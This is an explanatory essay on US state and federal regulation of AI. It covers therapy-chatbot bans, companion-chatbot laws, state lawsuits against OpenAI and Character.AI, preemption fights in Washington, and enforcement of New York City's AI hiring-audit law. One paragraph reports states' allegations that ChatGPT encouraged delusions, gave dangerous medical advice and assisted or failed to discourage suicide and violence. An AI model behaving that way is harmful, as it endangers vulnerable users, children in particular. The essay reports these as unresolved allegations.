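Illinois passed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* in August 2025 without waiting for the FDA. The act prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and keeping records, but they need a client's written consent before AI helps with a session that they record or transcribe. They may not let it hold therapeutic conversations with clients, make treatment decisions by itself or detect emotions. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000.

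The Act defines therapy as a service to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health. This is broader than the FDA's test, so a product the FDA considers a wellness product could count as therapy in Illinois. But the Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and self-help materials that do not claim to offer therapy. A chatbot that calls itself a therapist breaks the law, but a general chatbot that comforts a distressed user probably does not, because its maker does not offer it as therapy.

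The Illinois ban may therefore remove the wrong products. Ash, an app built specifically for emotional support, withdrew from the state and urged its users there to complain to legislators. Anyone in Illinois could still discuss the same problems with ChatGPT. The developer of a specialised app may at least employ psychologists and have a plan for users in crisis, though Illinois has no assurance of this.

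Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, makes a similar argument against federal device rules. It cites research in which Therabot, a chatbot, reduced symptoms of depression by 51%, and a study in which 72% of Ash users said they felt less lonely. The Therabot trial compared the chatbot's users with people on a waiting list, so it does not show whether the chatbot works as well as a therapist. Its researchers also monitored the conversations, which ordinary apps may not do. Ash's own developers conducted the other study, which relied on users' reports. These results are a reason to test such products before banning them, but they do not show that products without a comparable trial are safe.

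Opposition to AI therapy is also partly commercial. Illinois officials said the law would protect patients and "the jobs of Illinois' thousands of qualified behavioral health providers", according to Data Privacy and Security Insider (2025). Roth's suspicion that competitors encourage repugnance applies here, although therapists may also know more than most people about the harm bad therapy can do. Nevada passed a similar ban in 2025. Utah allowed mental health chatbots but required them to disclose that they are not human.

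### Companion chatbots

Other states have regulated chatbots that act as friends or partners, whether or not anyone calls them therapy. A New York law in force since November 2025 requires companies to tell users that a companion is not human, at the start of a conversation and every three hours if it continues. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to users who mention suicide. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure. If a company knows that a user is a child, it must remind the child every three hours to take a break, and it must take steps to prevent the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images.

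New York and California define AI companions differently in their laws. New York's law covers systems *designed* to simulate a lasting human relationship, for example by remembering earlier conversations and asking unprompted questions about feelings. California's covers systems *capable* of meeting a user's social needs, with exceptions for products such as customer service bots. A company can change how it describes a product more easily than what the product can do, so California's definition should be harder to avoid. It probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots that nobody sells as companions.

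California also lets people harmed by a violation sue for at least $1,000 per violation. In Acemoglu and Jackson's model, victims are the most willing to report violations, and the right to sue lets them act without waiting for an official. But a lonely user who likes the chatbot may not feel like a victim, and a reminder every three hours is easy to ignore. These laws keep AI companions legal and regulate how companies run them, which is similar to what most Americans in Lima and colleagues' survey wanted for AI in general.

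### Lawsuits under general law

States can also sue without classifying a chatbot, because consumer protection law forbids companies in almost any industry from deceiving the public. In January 2026 Kentucky sued Character Technologies, which runs the companion service Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls the suit the first state action against an AI chatbot.

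Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June. The state begins its complaint by disputing a statement from OpenAI's web page for parents (Florida Attorney General, 2026). It alleges that the company marketed ChatGPT aggressively while concealing serious risks (Fortune, 2026). Attorney General James Uthmeier said OpenAI had ignored safety warnings and "put children at great risk".

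Eleven days later, New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on behalf of 42 states, according to Harvey (2026) in *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. A subpoena demands information and does not accuse the company of breaking the law. Fortune reported that OpenAI said it would respond "constructively" and that it already had measures to protect its customers.

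On 14 October, eight more states sued OpenAI. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies. The courts have not yet ruled on the allegations.

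A company avoids FDA rules by not promising to treat an illness, but if it promises that its chatbot is safe for teenagers, it gives a state a claim to disprove. General law usually works only after somebody has been harmed, and a company cannot know in advance exactly what a court will require. A settlement with many states could also impose detailed rules on ChatGPT that no legislature has debated.

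### From a ten-year moratorium to an executive order

Technology companies and their allies in Washington want a single national policy. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version would have required states to agree not to regulate AI in order to receive some federal broadband money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

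The vote makes senators' opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn had agreed on a shorter moratorium with exceptions, and Cruz and other supporters voted to drop preemption entirely only after Blackburn abandoned the deal. Opposition was still unusually broad. Forty attorneys general, 17 Republican governors and child safety groups had written to Congress to defend the states' powers.

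Republicans tried again in November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws (Quinlan, 2025). When that attempt also failed, President Trump signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of their broadband funding. An executive order cannot block state laws, as Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) pointed out, although many headlines announced that Trump had done so. Preemption requires a federal law, or a regulation that a federal law authorises. In the dispute over event contracts, by contrast, the CFTC can cite a statute.

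The administration's later moves had the same weakness. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the White House asked Congress in March for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces federal consumer protection law, sought comments on a policy statement under which federal law would override conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, replied that the commission had no power to override state law.

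ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that states were still regulating AI six months after the order. The clearest retreat was in Colorado, whose 2024 AI Act had required companies to guard against discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Elon Musk's xAI sued to stop it, and the Justice Department joined the challenge. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based mainly on telling people when AI is involved. EPIC complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but they were not its only cause. The governor had expressed doubts when he signed the original Act, and legislators had already delayed it.

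### The bills in Congress

The leading bill in the House comes from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Their draft of June 2026 would have overridden some state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill as introduced, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. It would not affect general laws, rules for businesses that use AI, or protections for children.

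Most of the state actions against chatbots would probably survive, because Illinois regulates people who offer therapy and the attorneys general are relying largely on general law. But OpenAI both develops its model and offers it to the public, so courts would have to decide which of its duties it has as a developer.

On 19 November Trahan proposed going further with "floor preemption", under which a state law would stand if it protected people more than the federal one did. If federal law gave companies 15 days to report a serious incident, a state's three-day deadline would stand but a 30-day deadline would not. The laws are harder to compare when a state requires fewer audits but publishes their results in full. Congress would still have to specify who decides which law is more protective.

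A Senate draft bill reported in September would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two weeks later, the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Democrats won both chambers in November and take control in January. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the change in control could bring a federal standard but will not end the differences between states.

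Those differences cost companies money. A chatbot company must work out where each user is, how old the user is and which definitions apply. If it cost $50,000 to adapt a product to each state's law, a company operating in twenty such states would spend $1 million. OpenAI could easily afford that, but a start-up with ten employees might not survive, so differing state laws can protect the largest companies from competition. Companies can reduce the cost by applying the strictest rule everywhere, as food manufacturers did with Vermont's labels, but only if the rules are compatible. These costs are a reason to adopt one national rule, but the 2025 moratorium would have removed state rules without replacing them with a federal one.

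### Polls on speed and preemption

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, found that 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties' supporters, thought AI was developing too fast, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. This is strong evidence of general unease, but people who share it may want quite different laws. Someone who fears mass unemployment and someone who fears that children will befriend chatbots could both answer "too fast".

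A 2025 Gallup poll found that 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development even if it meant fewer rules. Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI, so hostility to the technology on the sponsor's part is unlikely to explain the result.

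Neither poll covered who should make the rules. The Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank that campaigned against preemption, commissioned a YouGov poll of Americans on that question in November 2025. Respondents opposed adding a ban on state AI laws to the annual defence bill by 57% to 19%. The result matches the sponsor's position, and the question combined two issues, because some people object to attaching unrelated measures to a defence bill whatever the measures do.

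Voters might answer differently if a poll offered a strong national law in exchange for weaker state powers, since more voters preferred federal oversight of prediction markets than state oversight. Americans therefore seem to oppose leaving AI without rules more clearly than they support regulation by any particular level of government. This still suggests a permissive mismatch under present federal policy, but a strict federal law that preempted the states might end it.

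### New York City's hiring law

State and city rules do little if companies can decide they are exempt. New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or ranks people for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for racial and gender bias every year, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates.

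The audit calculates an impact ratio, which compares how often the software selects people from different groups:

Impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If the software advances 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and keep using the software.

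Few employers published audit results or notices to candidates. Two months after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black found audit results from only five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

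The 95% of employers without a published audit did not necessarily break the law, because outsiders cannot tell whether a company uses a covered tool. If only the 18 employers that published audits used one, then every employer covered by the law had published. If 100 used one, 18% had published, and if 300 did, 6% had. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since a missing report could mean either that the employer broke the law or that the law did not apply. The survey was also done in the law's first year, when some employers may not have known about it.

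The city's rules make it easy for employers to conclude that they are exempt. A tool is covered only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgment, which means the employer must rely on the tool's score alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives the software's score a weight of 45% and an interview 55% is exempt, but would be covered if it swapped the weights, which applicants don't see. The EU's AI Act would treat the software as high-risk in both cases.

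Publishing an audit can also be riskier than not publishing one. An employer that doesn't publish faces fines that start at up to $500 and can later reach $1,500 per violation. Each day counts separately, so a year of violations could cost more than $500,000. But an employer that publishes a poor impact ratio gives rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published ratios were above 0.8. The software may have been that fair, or employers with worse results may have decided that the law did not apply to them.

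The state comptroller, who audits public bodies in New York, examined the city's enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city agency relied mainly on complaints and received only two in about two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software, 75% never reached the agency. The agency had checked 32 companies for compliance and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

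Complaints were always likely to be rare. An applicant cannot tell from a rejection email that software made the decision, and an employee who knows may not want to report the company. Without complaints, the city would have to look inside companies to see how they use a tool's scores, because a website cannot show how much weight the scores get. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the agency accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, so enforcement may have improved since.

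The comptroller has found a similar weakness in the city's oversight of its own AI. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (September 2026) reports that the city relied on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use. A city spokesman said the latest annual report, in March, listed a record number of tools.
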